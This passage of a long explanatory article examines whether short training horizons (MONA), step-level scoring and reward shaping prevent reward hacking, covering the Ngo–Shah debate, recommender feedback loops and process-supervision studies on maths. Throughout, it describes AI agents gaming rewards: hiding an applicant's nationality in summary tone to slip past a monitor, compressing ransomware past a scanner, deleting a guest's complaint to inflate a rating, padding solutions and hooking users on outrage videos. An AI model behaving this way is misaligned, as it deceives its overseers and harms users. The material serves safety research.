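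Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA works by changing the agent's incentives or only because the agent never finds the hack. They used MONA to train a neural network in the same grid, starting from a policy that always cheated. The cheating disappeared in about as many updates as the network needed to learn the intended behaviour from scratch with MONA. Because this agent had already discovered the hack, a lack of exploration can't explain the result.

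Another variation removed the approval. The agent could complete the task only with a longer horizon, but it cheated less than an agent with very noisy approval. At least in this environment, the short horizon prevented the hacking and the approval made the agent competent.

A longer horizon does not always lead to more reward, however. The paper gives a small counterexample with two paths:

| Path | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
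|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | +1 | −10 | +100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | +10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent with a one-step horizon takes the upper path, because that path gives a reward of 1 and the lower path gives −1. With a two-step horizon, the agent takes the lower path, because the total reward there is 9, compared with −9 on the upper path. With the full horizon, it takes the upper path again, so the one-step agent does well, but only by luck.

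An agent can reach a hack by accident in the same way. If the first move of a long hack scores well in the short term, the agent will make that move for the short-term score, and the hack's reward may then fall within its horizon. For this reason, nobody has proved that M-step training rules out hacks longer than M steps. The researchers expect such accidents to be rare, and much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks. Lindner told AXRP that they had looked for assumptions that would yield a strong theoretical guarantee but hadn't found any they were happy with.

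### What the comparison leaves open

Because both methods received the same scores from the same evaluators at the same times, the experiments give good evidence that passing rewards backwards caused the hacking. They give much weaker evidence about how often this would happen in ordinary use. The researchers designed the environments to contain a hack that increased reward and was easy to recognise. The language model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024. In the programming task, the researchers told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution, because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it. They believe this instruction subtly affected what the model explored and learned.

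In another environment, the hack the researchers expected didn't appear. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed to have the higher spending limit in half of them. The researchers predicted that ordinary training over the whole series would teach the agents to let whoever had the higher limit win at a very low price, while MONA, which learned from one auction at a time, would leave them competing. The ordinary agents tried forms of coordination, and earned more when they did, but they eventually returned to bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training several agents over long episodes. The result is inconclusive, but it shows that a learner can fail to find a multi-step hack even when its horizon is long enough for it to benefit from one.

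Lindner said that Farquhar and colleagues had hoped for much more realistic demonstrations but hadn't managed them, because multi-step reinforcement learning on language models was very hard to get working at the time. He accepted that nobody would try to build a good coding agent the way their experiment did. By mid-2025 he expected realistic tests to be much easier. But in the discussion of their post, one of them wrote that the core team had moved on to other things.

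Searches covering late 2025 to October 2026 found no experiment that varied the horizon for language-model agents while holding their scores fixed. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) uses the gridworld again. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a different remedy for reward hacking. It leaves multi-turn tasks to future work but notes that hacking may be more pronounced in them because a model can exploit the reward through a series of actions.

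Researchers still train agents at the other extreme. *EPO* (2025) uses γ = 1 and gives a single reward at the end of the task, so every turn gets credit for that reward. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also describes training with a reward only at the end. Turning such a system into MONA would require both setting γ = 0 and supplying approval scores for the earlier turns.

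### Hacks that fit inside one step

The programming task contained a second hack that MONA wasn't designed to prevent. At step 2, the agent could write a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected output, without solving the general problem. This earns full marks within a single step, so training rewards it at any horizon. The hack sometimes occurred under MONA, although Lindner said it was more common under ordinary training and he didn't know why.

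Preventing one kind of hack can strengthen the incentive for another. The researchers' penalty for long code prevented programs with a special case for every test, since such programs are long. The same penalty probably made the multi-step hack more attractive under ordinary training, because trivial tests allow very short programs.

When the MONA work came out, one of the researchers wrote in the same online discussion that there wasn't much serious reward hacking happening. More recent evidence suggests otherwise. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that agents often hard-code solutions to the automated tests that check their work, and sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat.

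Preference training on single replies already has a one-step horizon, and it still leads to reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that models trained this way learned habits that the reward model overrated, such as stacking several questions in one reply. Some of the same habits appeared when the training covered whole simulated conversations. In both cases, the reward model's scores kept rising while results on a separate benchmark, MindEval, first improved and then declined. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two set-ups differed in more than their horizon. But a short horizon wouldn't be expected to prevent habits that raise the reward within a single reply.

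The case for MONA therefore depends on single-step hacks being easier to deal with. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a single action gives an agent fewer ways to undermine the evaluation and less scope to affect the world. Lindner adds that in a long sequence, each of the first few steps can look a little odd but tolerable, until the evaluator faces a situation they don't understand and has to trust the numerical score. These reasons are plausible, but the experiments didn't measure whether evaluators catch more single-step hacks than multi-step ones.

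The argument also requires the steps to be small, as in the dashboard example. Many tasks have a natural step, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website, but developers may want larger ones. For an agent that operates a computer, one of the researchers suggested grouping about a hundred actions, such as clicks, into a single step. Lindner gave the example of evaluating a research agent's approach after an hour instead of waiting a day for the final result. In an hour of computer work, the environment responds many times, so the hour contains many steps by the paper's definition. Treating it as one step removes the protection against hacks that start and earn their reward within the hour.

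Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no longer than evaluators can judge accurately, and safely shorter than the agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous. Lindner suggests estimating the danger by working out what harm a model could do on each timescale, and separately testing how reliable the evaluators are. AI assistance might help evaluators judge longer steps, but a more capable agent could do more damage in a short one. In the gridworld, the researchers could see exactly where the safe range ended because they had designed the hack. A developer who doesn't know what the hack will be has to guess conservatively, and the paper leaves open how short a step would have to be for strongly superhuman systems.

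## Can long-run results re-enter through the score?

A one-step horizon stops training from crediting an action with rewards that arrive later, but the action's own score can still reflect later results. In the dashboard example, the company kept the one-step horizon but waited for the dashboard's reading before scoring step 1, and training favoured tampering again. The protection therefore also depends on how much an action's score varies with what actually happened after it (outcome dependence).

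### Two meanings of myopic training

In 2020, the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah debated whether myopic training makes systems safer. Ngo doubted it, while Shah, who later became the senior author of the MONA work, defended it. One of Ngo's objections was that an evaluator would have to judge each action before seeing its results. Shah replied that a developer could let the agent finish the episode, show the evaluator everything that happened, and then collect a separate score for each action. The training algorithm would still update each action using only that action's score.

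Ngo answered that people were using "myopic" in two ways. It could mean that the agent does no credit assignment, or that the evaluation of an action ignores its observed effects. In Shah's setup, the agent does no credit assignment, but the evaluator sees all the effects.

Ngo thought this removed the main safety benefit. Suppose an email assistant sends its user twenty progress reports that gradually create a false impression that a project is going very well. The user then looks back over the reports and, still misled, gives each one a 9. Training then reinforces all twenty. Ordinary training would have done the same if the user had given a high reward only to the last report, because the algorithm would have assigned credit for that reward to the other nineteen, as the user did here by hand.

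Ngo called this arrangement "semi-myopia" because the training algorithm is myopic but the evaluations draw on actual consequences. He thought it would make capable agents easier to train than foresight scores would, but would also leave more room for manipulation.

Shah accepted the point about manipulation. If a developer is worried about manipulation that takes N actions, he wrote, the agent shouldn't get to take N actions before anyone evaluates them. But he thought rewards go wrong in many other ways. In a well-known example, a boat in a racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. A person scoring the boat's individual moves would not have approved of the circling, even after watching the whole episode. He argued more generally that a small error in a reward function can make a catastrophic plan optimal, whereas a small error in approval is unlikely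 to do so.

Ngo wasn't convinced that approval differs so much from reward. An evaluator might approve of whatever she expects will lead to the agent collecting more berries. If gaining control over people and resources would help with this, she would approve of that too. Shah responded that the evaluator would disapprove once she saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries. But an evaluator who gives rewards could also penalise a power grab she noticed, so Ngo didn't see why approval had an advantage.

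By the end, both thought their main disagreement was about how people judge actions, and they did not resolve it. Ngo expected that anyone supervising a highly capable agent would have to estimate the consequences of each action, and would then face the same problems as someone scoring outcomes. Shah thought people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb. He noted that most people reject killing one person for organs that would save five, and do so without working out the consequences. He also assumed that the evaluator would be more capable than the agent, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

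### Trading the horizon for the score

Ngo also had a mathematical argument that the horizon means little by itself. Any set of approval scores can be converted into ordinary rewards that favour the same behaviour over a full horizon. The conversion is

reward = approval of this action − γ × highest approval available at the next step

In the dashboard example, the honest design had a foresight score of 0.6 and a later reading of 0.7, while the tampered design had a foresight score of 0.5 and a later reading of 1.0. If those readings are the highest scores available at step 2 and γ = 1, the honest design's converted reward is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 and the tampered design's is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. Full-horizon training adds the readings back, giving totals of 0.6 and 0.5. It now favours the honest design, because the conversion had already subtracted the benefit of the inflated reading.

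Conversely, if the company gives step 1 the full-horizon totals of 1.3 and 1.5 as its scores, an agent with a one-step horizon learns to tamper. Shah agreed that the two forms of feedback were equivalent in this sense, but he saw no reason to convert approval into rewards, because the evaluator has already assigned the credit and the agent would have to work it out again. Still, a developer who reports only that training had a one-step horizon has said very little about the incentives it created.

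Ngo argued that an AI system could manipulate an evaluator even through her own predictions of what it will write. He imagined a system that writes bestselling novels one paragraph at a time, and an evaluator who scores each paragraph before the system writes the next. The system plans a good novel that also contains pro-AI propaganda. To judge whether the opening paragraph will lead to a bestseller, the evaluator has to predict the rest of the book. If she predicts it in enough detail, she effectively reads the propaganda, becomes a little more sympathetic to AI, and scores the opening a little higher.

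A vaguer prediction might not persuade her of anything, but Ngo thought it would also be too vague for training a capable agent. Someone supervising the design of a rocket may need to know months ahead which nuts and bolts it will require, and he doubted that predictions could be precise enough for engineering but too imprecise to work as propaganda. This is the weaker part of his case, because people often recognise propaganda without being persuaded by it, and he offered no evidence that a forecast of a persuasive text is as persuasive as the text itself.

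### A frozen model finishes the loan task

Farquhar and colleagues later tested what happens when approval depends on an outcome. They reused their loan task, where an agent with a one-step horizon had kept the applicant's nationality out of its summaries while a monitor scored them.

The researchers then kept the one-step horizon but changed the source of the summary's score. They gave each summary to a frozen model, which accepted or rejected the application, and used the result of that decision as the summary's approval. This might seem safe, since the agent can't develop a private code with a model that never learns.

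The hacking still came back. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model responded to that tone without any training. Tests that changed only the nationality on an application showed that nationality was still causing the decisions.

The agent from ordinary training had used tone in the same way, as two of its summaries show. Both were about an applicant who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, and neither mentioned her nationality. When the application listed her as Welsh, which in this invented data meant the right answer was to accept, the agent wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the application listed her as English, the agent warned that the same figures left very little disposable income.

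A short horizon doesn't help here. An honest summary can still earn at most 0.4 on average. Suppose a slanted summary leads the frozen model to the right answer 90% of the time, earning an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This is part of the summary's own score, so slanting the summary has become a single-step reward hack.

Unlike in the main experiments, the researchers kept the horizon the same and varied the score, so this is the most direct evidence that a one-step horizon is not enough. But they changed more than the timing of the score, because the monitor only checked for nationality, while the frozen model's decisions also reflected which applications the data counted as good.

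The gridworld approval was also based on how a fixed policy would finish the task, but that policy never exploited a blocked camera. The frozen loan model did respond to the slant. Approval based on a simulated ending is therefore much riskier if the agent can steer whatever finishes the episode into completing the hack.

### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways of producing approval scores, in roughly decreasing order of safety. They are all compatible with a one-step horizon.

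**The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves.** The overseer is the person or system responsible for the scores, and they approve an action if it would help them reach the goal from there. An email assistant would get credit for drafting an agenda the user could take into a meeting, but not for opening a negotiation that only the assistant could conduct, however well that might go. This method lets very little through except the overseer's own mistakes and actions that look better than they are.

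**The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.** The overseer has to see why the action helps, but no longer has to be able to finish the job, and doesn't observe what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and say they used this kind of approval in their main experiments. If Ngo is right about predictions, his novelist example would be a problem for this method, because the overseer has to imagine what the agent will do.

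They give an example of what it should prevent. A company trains an agent to make money using a computer, and the agent discovers that it can send ransomware. A scanner checks outgoing code and catches it. If training rewards the agent for results and penalises it when the scanner flags its code, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. With approval based on the overseer's prediction, compressing the code earns no extra reward, even if the overseer hasn't thought of the trick, because it doesn't look any more useful than leaving the code alone.

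**The overseer asks a better predictor.** The predictor could be a research team, or a prediction market in which traders bet on how well the action will turn out. The agent can now get credit for plans that the predictor understands but the overseer doesn't. In the loan task, however, traders might notice the slant in a summary and correctly bet that it will get a high reward. They have no reason to tell the overseer that the reward would come from discrimination. The overseer then unknowingly approves the hack, even though nobody has observed an outcome.

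So outcome dependence does not quite measure how dangerous this method is. As with a forecast of the dashboard's reading, excluding observed results helps only if the predictor is judging whether the work is good or cannot foresee the gain from the hack.

**The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in the real environment.** The approval is the reward the overseer then gets. This excludes hacks that the overseer would almost never carry out, but not hacks the overseer might complete without realising. The agent also gains by nudging the overseer towards the remaining steps of a hack. The frozen loan model was an example of this, with the model acting as the overseer.

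**The agent finishes the task in a simulator.** The overseer watches the simulated consequences and uses them to score the original action. If the simulator is perfect, the incentives are about the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. If it's imperfect, the agent at least has no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. In a simulated office without a working payroll system, for example, an assistant can't learn that interfering with payroll raises its score. Farquhar and colleagues note that a developer could just as well use ordinary reinforcement learning inside the simulator.

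**The overseer replays the real episode.** The agent finishes the episode in the real world, and the overseer then uses the final reward to calculate the credit that ordinary training would have given each step. The algorithm still has a one-step horizon, but the method has no safety benefit.

This ordering rests mostly on argument. The researchers compared the second method with a version of the fourth in one small task, and leave testing the whole range in a realistic setting to future work. They expect that, with perfect optimisation, methods that depend more on outcomes will generally get higher observed rewards and be less safe.

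### Retraining on a longer metric

Companies have ordinary reasons to include later results in a score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems that can change what their users want. In one example, a recommender system can show a user clickbait or proper news. Clickbait gets a better reaction at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the service, so a system picks it if it optimises only the immediate reaction, but not if it looks further ahead. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring optimisation over longer periods.

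A longer horizon can also make other kinds of influence worthwhile. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially rates this influence at −100, but after converting he rates each further instance at +100. Over three or more steps, the system gets the most reward by converting him. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

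A company might try to get the benefits of both by keeping a one-step horizon but scoring each recommendation on several days of engagement. With repeated retraining, this can produce the same behaviour as full reinforcement learning, which illustrates Carroll and colleagues' warning that it's often not obvious whether a system is truly myopic.

Suppose a video service has two kinds of user, neutral and hooked, and two kinds of video, good and outrage. The numbers below are invented.

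| User today | Video | Engagement today | User tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Good | 2 | Neutral |
| Neutral | Outrage | 1 | Hooked |
| Hooked | Good | 2 | Neutral |
| Hooked | Outrage | 4 | Hooked |

The company scores each video by the engagement it gets today plus the same user's engagement tomorrow. The current version of the system selects tomorrow's video. At each retraining, the system learns to show each kind of user the video with the higher score, and no reward passes from one recommendation to another.

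The service starts by showing everyone good videos, apart from a few trials of outrage videos. For a neutral user, a good video today and another tomorrow score 2 + 2 = 4. An outrage video scores 1 today and leaves the user hooked, but the system will show a good video worth 2 tomorrow, for a total of 3, so training keeps good videos for neutral users. For a hooked user, showing outrage today gives a total of 4 + 2 = 6, compared with 2 + 2 = 4 for a good video, so the retrained system starts showing outrage to the few users who are already hooked.

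This changes the comparison for neutral users. A neutral user who sees outrage today is hooked by tomorrow, when the system will now show more outrage and score 4. Outrage therefore scores 1 + 4 = 5 for a neutral user, while a good video still scores 4. The next retraining selects outrage for neutral users because of the engagement it brings the next day, and in that sense the system begins to hook them deliberately.

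| System in use | Neutral user, good against outrage | Hooked user, good against outrage | System after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good videos for everyone | 4 to 3 | 4 to 6 | Outrage for hooked users only |
| Outrage for hooked users only | 4 to 5 | 4 to 8 | Outrage for everyone |
| Outrage for everyone | 3 to 5 | 3 to 8 | No change |

Full reinforcement learning would also choose outrage for everyone, provided it gave enough weight to the future. Starting from a neutral user, constant outrage yields engagement of 1 on the first day and 4 on every later day, while constant good videos yield 2 every day. Outrage has the higher discounted total whenever the discount factor γ is above one third. A company that scored videos only on today's engagement would never hook anyone, because good videos beat outrage by 2 to 1 for neutral users, but users who were already hooked would stay hooked.

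The general procedure is called policy iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning. If the score covers the whole future, the score of showing video a to user s in round k is

score = r(s, a) + γVₖ(s′)

where r(s, a) is today's engagement, s′ is the user's condition tomorrow, and Vₖ(s′) is the total engagement that the policy in use during round k will get from such a user. Choosing the video with the highest score gives a policy at least as good, by this measure, as the one before.

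Farquhar and colleagues use this fact to show that MONA can outperform imitation. If approval equals the reward that an expert would go on to collect, a MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, which they describe as a one-step improvement. The expert stays fixed in their proof. If the developer instead replaces the expert with the newly trained agent and repeats the process, each round adds another improvement. With a finite number of situations and actions, this continues until the policy is optimal over the full horizon, including any reward hacks that the measure allows.

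The exact result requires that the system can tell the relevant situations apart, such as neutral from hooked. The company must also try every option in every situation often enough to measure its effects, and run each version long enough for its effects to show up in the score. In general, the score must cover the whole future. A two-day score leads to the full-horizon policy here, but in other cases it can miss a benefit that arrives on day three. A real company would meet these conditions only approximately, but it could still move a long way towards the full-horizon policy without anyone choosing a long horizon.

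The loop depends on the score changing when the system changes. Suppose the company instead scored every video by always assuming that tomorrow's user would see a good video. Good videos would keep beating outrage by 4 to 3 for neutral users, however often the company retrained. This resembles the gridworld approval, which came from a policy that never changed.

A human evaluator could create the same loop. An editor who scores videos in advance gives foresight scores. But if she studies last month's engagement figures and adjusts her predictions to match, she will eventually learn that outrage leads to high engagement later. She would still give each score before that recommendation had any consequences. So a developer who wants foresight scores also has to decide what the evaluator may learn from previous episodes.

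### Selection outside the training run

Long-run results can also affect a myopic system when a developer chooses between several trained versions of it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this with simple experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if some behaviour would improve a system's performance but the system learns as if it would not. For example, a myopic system has a hidden incentive to change its users today if that could help it perform better tomorrow.

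They studied the effect of adding an outer loop around the ordinary training, which they call the inner loop. Their main outer loop was population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. After a set number of steps, the software replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then randomly adjusts settings such as how fast each one learns. A company does something similar if it trains several myopic agents and keeps those with the best results.

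In one test, an agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Its reward at each step is:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more at the current step, whatever the agent did last time, but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Because the inner loop used γ = 0, the agent should be myopic and defect. Cooperation is the failure here because it means the agent has learned to sacrifice present reward for future reward.

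Without an outer loop, the basic learners almost always defected. With population-based training, they often cooperated, particularly when the population was large and the outer loop intervened frequently. The reward and the inner loop's discount factor were the same in both cases.

The same pattern appeared in a prediction task. The learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best immediate answer was always zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable in future, and so easier to predict. Learners under ordinary training gave the intended answer, while those under population-based training often made worse immediate predictions that made the task easier later.

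An outer loop can produce cooperation even when it compares learners after every single step. Krueger and colleagues found this with population-based training. They also tried a different outer loop that maximised total reward over a set number of steps, and it produced cooperation only when it covered more than one step, as expected. The likely reason for the population-based result is that an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time too, so its current reward is usually 0, while a habitual defector's is usually −0.5. Selecting on the current reward therefore favours cooperators, although cooperating never increases the current reward.

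The same correlation can mislead a learner without any outer loop. The researchers also trained five agents with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, again with γ = 0. If the agent's previous action were equally often cooperation and defection, defecting would earn an average reward of 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would learn to defect. But an agent that mostly repeats itself sees mainly the −0.5 for repeated defection and the 0 for repeated cooperation, so cooperating appears better. Three of the five agents kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore did not guarantee myopic behaviour, even in a game with two actions.

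Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. It rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to whichever learner arrives next. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, where up to 20% of actions were still cooperative.

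The remedy did not work well in their more realistic test, a simulated news service. The system predicted which type of article each user would click and put one type at the top. Seeing an article on a topic increased a user's interest in it, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The system could therefore become more accurate either by predicting better or by making its audience more predictable. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners and selection after every 10 steps, and compared them with trials without selection.

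Selection made the system accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The extra change appeared only once accuracy passed 60%. Below that level, selection caused less change than ordinary training, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could take advantage of the incentive. The simulation was built so that recommendations would change users, so it can't show how large the effect would be on a real service. Population-based training is an unusually powerful form of selection because it copies the learners as well as their settings. A developer who compares a handful of finished agents once would apply much less selection pressure, but would still select on long-run results if the comparison used them.

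## Does scoring every step make a system safer than scoring the whole episode?

The ordinary agents in the MONA experiments received a separate score for every step and hacked their rewards anyway. Finer feedback can still seem safer in itself, because scoring every step appears to leave less room for reaching a good result by bad means.

### Step scores that add up to a final score

Suppose an email assistant is arranging a dinner, and the company can estimate at any moment what rating the user will give at the end. Call this estimate V. The company scores each step by how much it changes the estimate:

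score = V(next situation) − V(current situation)

If the estimate starts at V₀ and the task takes three steps, the total is

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + (V₃ − V₂) = V₃ − V₀

The sum telescopes, meaning the middle terms cancel and leave V₃ − V₀. The assistant can't change V₀, so training on the undiscounted total favours whatever leads to the highest V₃, just as a single rating at the end would.

Suppose the estimate starts at 5, and booking a restaurant raises it to 7. The assistant then sends the guests the menu, one replies that she can't eat anything on it, and the estimate drops to 4. The assistant deletes her reply before the user sees it, and the estimate rises to 8. The three steps score +2, −3 and +4, so deleting the reply scores highest. Finding another restaurant instead would have annoyed the user slightly and raised the estimate only to 7, for a score of +3. Deleting the reply scores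 one point more than that, the same margin as if the user rated only the finished dinner.

The same cancellation explains the earlier objection to Christiano's before-and-after reward. Over a full horizon, that reward also depends only on how good things seem at the end.

### Reward shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved a more general result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They studied reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards along the way to help an agent learn. The danger is that the agent will pursue the extra rewards instead of the task. Ng and colleagues showed how to avoid this. The developer chooses a potential Φ, which can be any function that assigns a number to each situation, and adds the following to the task's own reward:

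F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor used in training. Adding the extra rewards does not change which policies are optimal.

To see why, add up the extra rewards from some situation onwards:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀

If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, every term except the first cancels. All actions available in the current situation lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

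The result has conditions. The potential must depend only on the situation and not on how the agent got there. Training must also count the whole future, with the same γ. If episodes end, the potential should be the same at every ending, because otherwise a leftover term makes some endings more attractive than others. (In the dinner example, that leftover term was the entire reward, since the user gave no separate rating.)

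Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any extra reward that isn't potential-based may make a worse policy optimal. They traced some well-known shaping "bugs" to such rewards. Knox and Stone's mountain-car agents, which drove in circuits, fit the same pattern. With γ = 1, potential-based rewards add up to zero around a loop, because the agent ends where it started, so they would never have made circling worthwhile.

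The theorem is about which policies are optimal, and real training often stops before it finds one. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based rewards have the same effect on every update as starting the agent with Φ as its initial estimate of each state's value. A good estimate can make learning much faster, and it can also change what the agent tries and so which of several equally good policies it finds. If an honest dinner and a dishonest one could both earn an 8, both would remain optimal, but a potential that rises when the assistant answers a complaint might lead it to the honest one first, while a badly chosen potential might lead it to the dishonest one first.

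### How much a final score already reveals

If forty emails about a dinner share one rating, that rating alone doesn't show which emails mattered. Over thousands of dinners, though, it becomes clearer which kinds of emails tend to come with high ratings. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, worked out how much a learner loses by seeing only the total for each episode instead of a score for each step.

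Their method takes recorded episodes, each with a single total, and looks for the step-scoring function whose sums best match those totals. The developer can then fill in the missing step scores and use any algorithm that expects them. For any policy, the true expected total and the total predicted from the recovered scores differ, up to a constant, by at most

H^1.5 × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded episodes and M is the number of scoring functions under consideration, one of which must be the true one. This is what it means for outcome supervision to be no harder statistically than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the horizon. Those factors can still be expensive. To guarantee the same error with twice as many steps, the bound requires eight times as many episodes.

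C measures how well the recorded episodes cover what the new policy does. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often the records contain it. For example, an episode might consist of 20 yes-or-no choices, where earlier choices don't affect later situations and the recorded answers are random. A policy that always answers yes gives that answer twice as often as the records do at each choice, so C = 2. But it produces the full sequence of 20 yeses about a million times as often. Researchers had usually assumed that learning from totals would depend on the ratio for full sequences, but Jia and colleagues proved that it depends only on C.

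Jia and colleagues note that this advantage mostly disappears for a language model that treats each word or word fragment as a step. The situation is then the whole text so far, so once two sequences differ, they never reach the same situation again, and the two ratios become essentially the same. Their guarantee also covers only data collected in advance, and they leave learning from fresh attempts to future work.

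The most important assumption for safety is that each total is the sum of the true step scores. Both learners then maximise the same quantity, so if deleting complaints raises the total, the step scores must reward it too. In practice, a reviewer who reads individual steps might add a new penalty, such as 5 for deleting the guest's reply. That would change which behaviour is best, but so would subtracting 5 from the final rating. In both cases, the protection comes from someone noticing the deletion and objecting to it.

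### The first comparisons on maths problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a natural-language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one bad reasoning step. In one solution with a trace error, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still correctly concluded that a man uses 12 face masks every two days.

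For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and the researchers picked one by majority vote or with a reward model. They trained the outcome reward model to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer. They trained the process reward model on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake.

| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
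|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement from outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
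| Imitation, then reinforcement from process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows show that rewarding only final answers produced about as many right answers as imitation, but with much worse reasoning. This is evidence that a system can receive full reward for a result it reached through bad reasoning. The comparison isn't a clean test of granularity, though, because the imitating model had seen complete human solutions and the other model had not.

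Replacing the outcome reward model with the process reward model made little difference. The outcome model was trained without human judgements of steps, yet its predictions agreed with those judgements 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising bad steps was easier than recognising wrong answers, which would have required solving the problem. The small differences between the lowest trace errors mean very little, because the 3.4% could be anything from 0% to 6.8%, depending on whether both raters or only one had to object.

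The last two rows differ in horizon as well as granularity. When training with the process reward model, the researchers treated each step as its own episode, which gave the training a one-step horizon. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, the software kept the highest-scoring one, and the process continued from there.

In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar comparison on the competition problems in the MATH dataset, using 800,000 human labels for individual steps. They generated many solutions to each problem and selected the one each reward model scored highest. The process reward model's selections were correct more often, and the gap widened as the number of candidates increased. Selecting solutions with the process reward model solved 78% of a representative set of test problems.

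OpenAI argued that process supervision is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse and is more likely to produce reasoning that people can follow. It called the gain in accuracy a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. But the experiment measured only how often the chosen solution had the right answer. The growing lead suggests that step-level scoring is less likely to rank a wrong solution first when there are many finished solutions to choose from. It doesn't show what would happen if a model were trained to maximise those scores.

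Uesato and colleagues made a more ambitious claim, that process-based feedback removes the incentive to tamper with the evaluation. If users rate each action separately, an assistant gets no reward for making them easier to please later. They presented this as a motivation that experiments had yet to confirm. The argument also depends on a short horizon, because if training adds up later ratings, the assistant is rewarded for making users easier to please. They also warned that maths is an unusually favourable test, since a bad step usually spoils the answer, whereas manipulating a user may well improve the user's rating.

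### Training against a step scorer

Many process reward models learn to estimate how likely a solution is to end well after each line. A developer who trains on these estimates has to decide how to combine them. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds them up, which creates a problem even when every estimate is accurate. Suppose a model starts with a 0.7 chance of solving some problem, and compare two invented solutions:

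| Solution | Chance of success after each line | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Padded and wrong | 0.8 six times, then 0 | 4.8 | −0.7 |

Adding up the chances of success after each step rewards the model for staying in a promising position as long as possible. If the scores are instead the changes in those chances, the intermediate values cancel and the total depends only on how the solution ends. Jia and colleagues proved more generally that scoring each step by its advantage over some reference policy leaves the best policy unchanged. Scoring it by the expected final result after the step can make training favour a policy whose reward is at least 1/3 below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1.

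In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on MATH with a reward for correct answers plus the summed scores of a process reward model. The model ended up less accurate than one trained with the correct-answer reward alone. It had learned to write many more steps, most of them useless, and eventually some contained only a single word or an emoji. In one solution, the process reward model scored such steps at only 0.12 to 0.20, but each one still raised the solution's total reward, which reached 146.42.

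Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. One caps the scores so that a good step earns zero and a bad step earns a negative score. The other uses the difference between neighbouring steps' scores, so most of the scores cancel when the differences are added up. They report that both consistently stabilised training.

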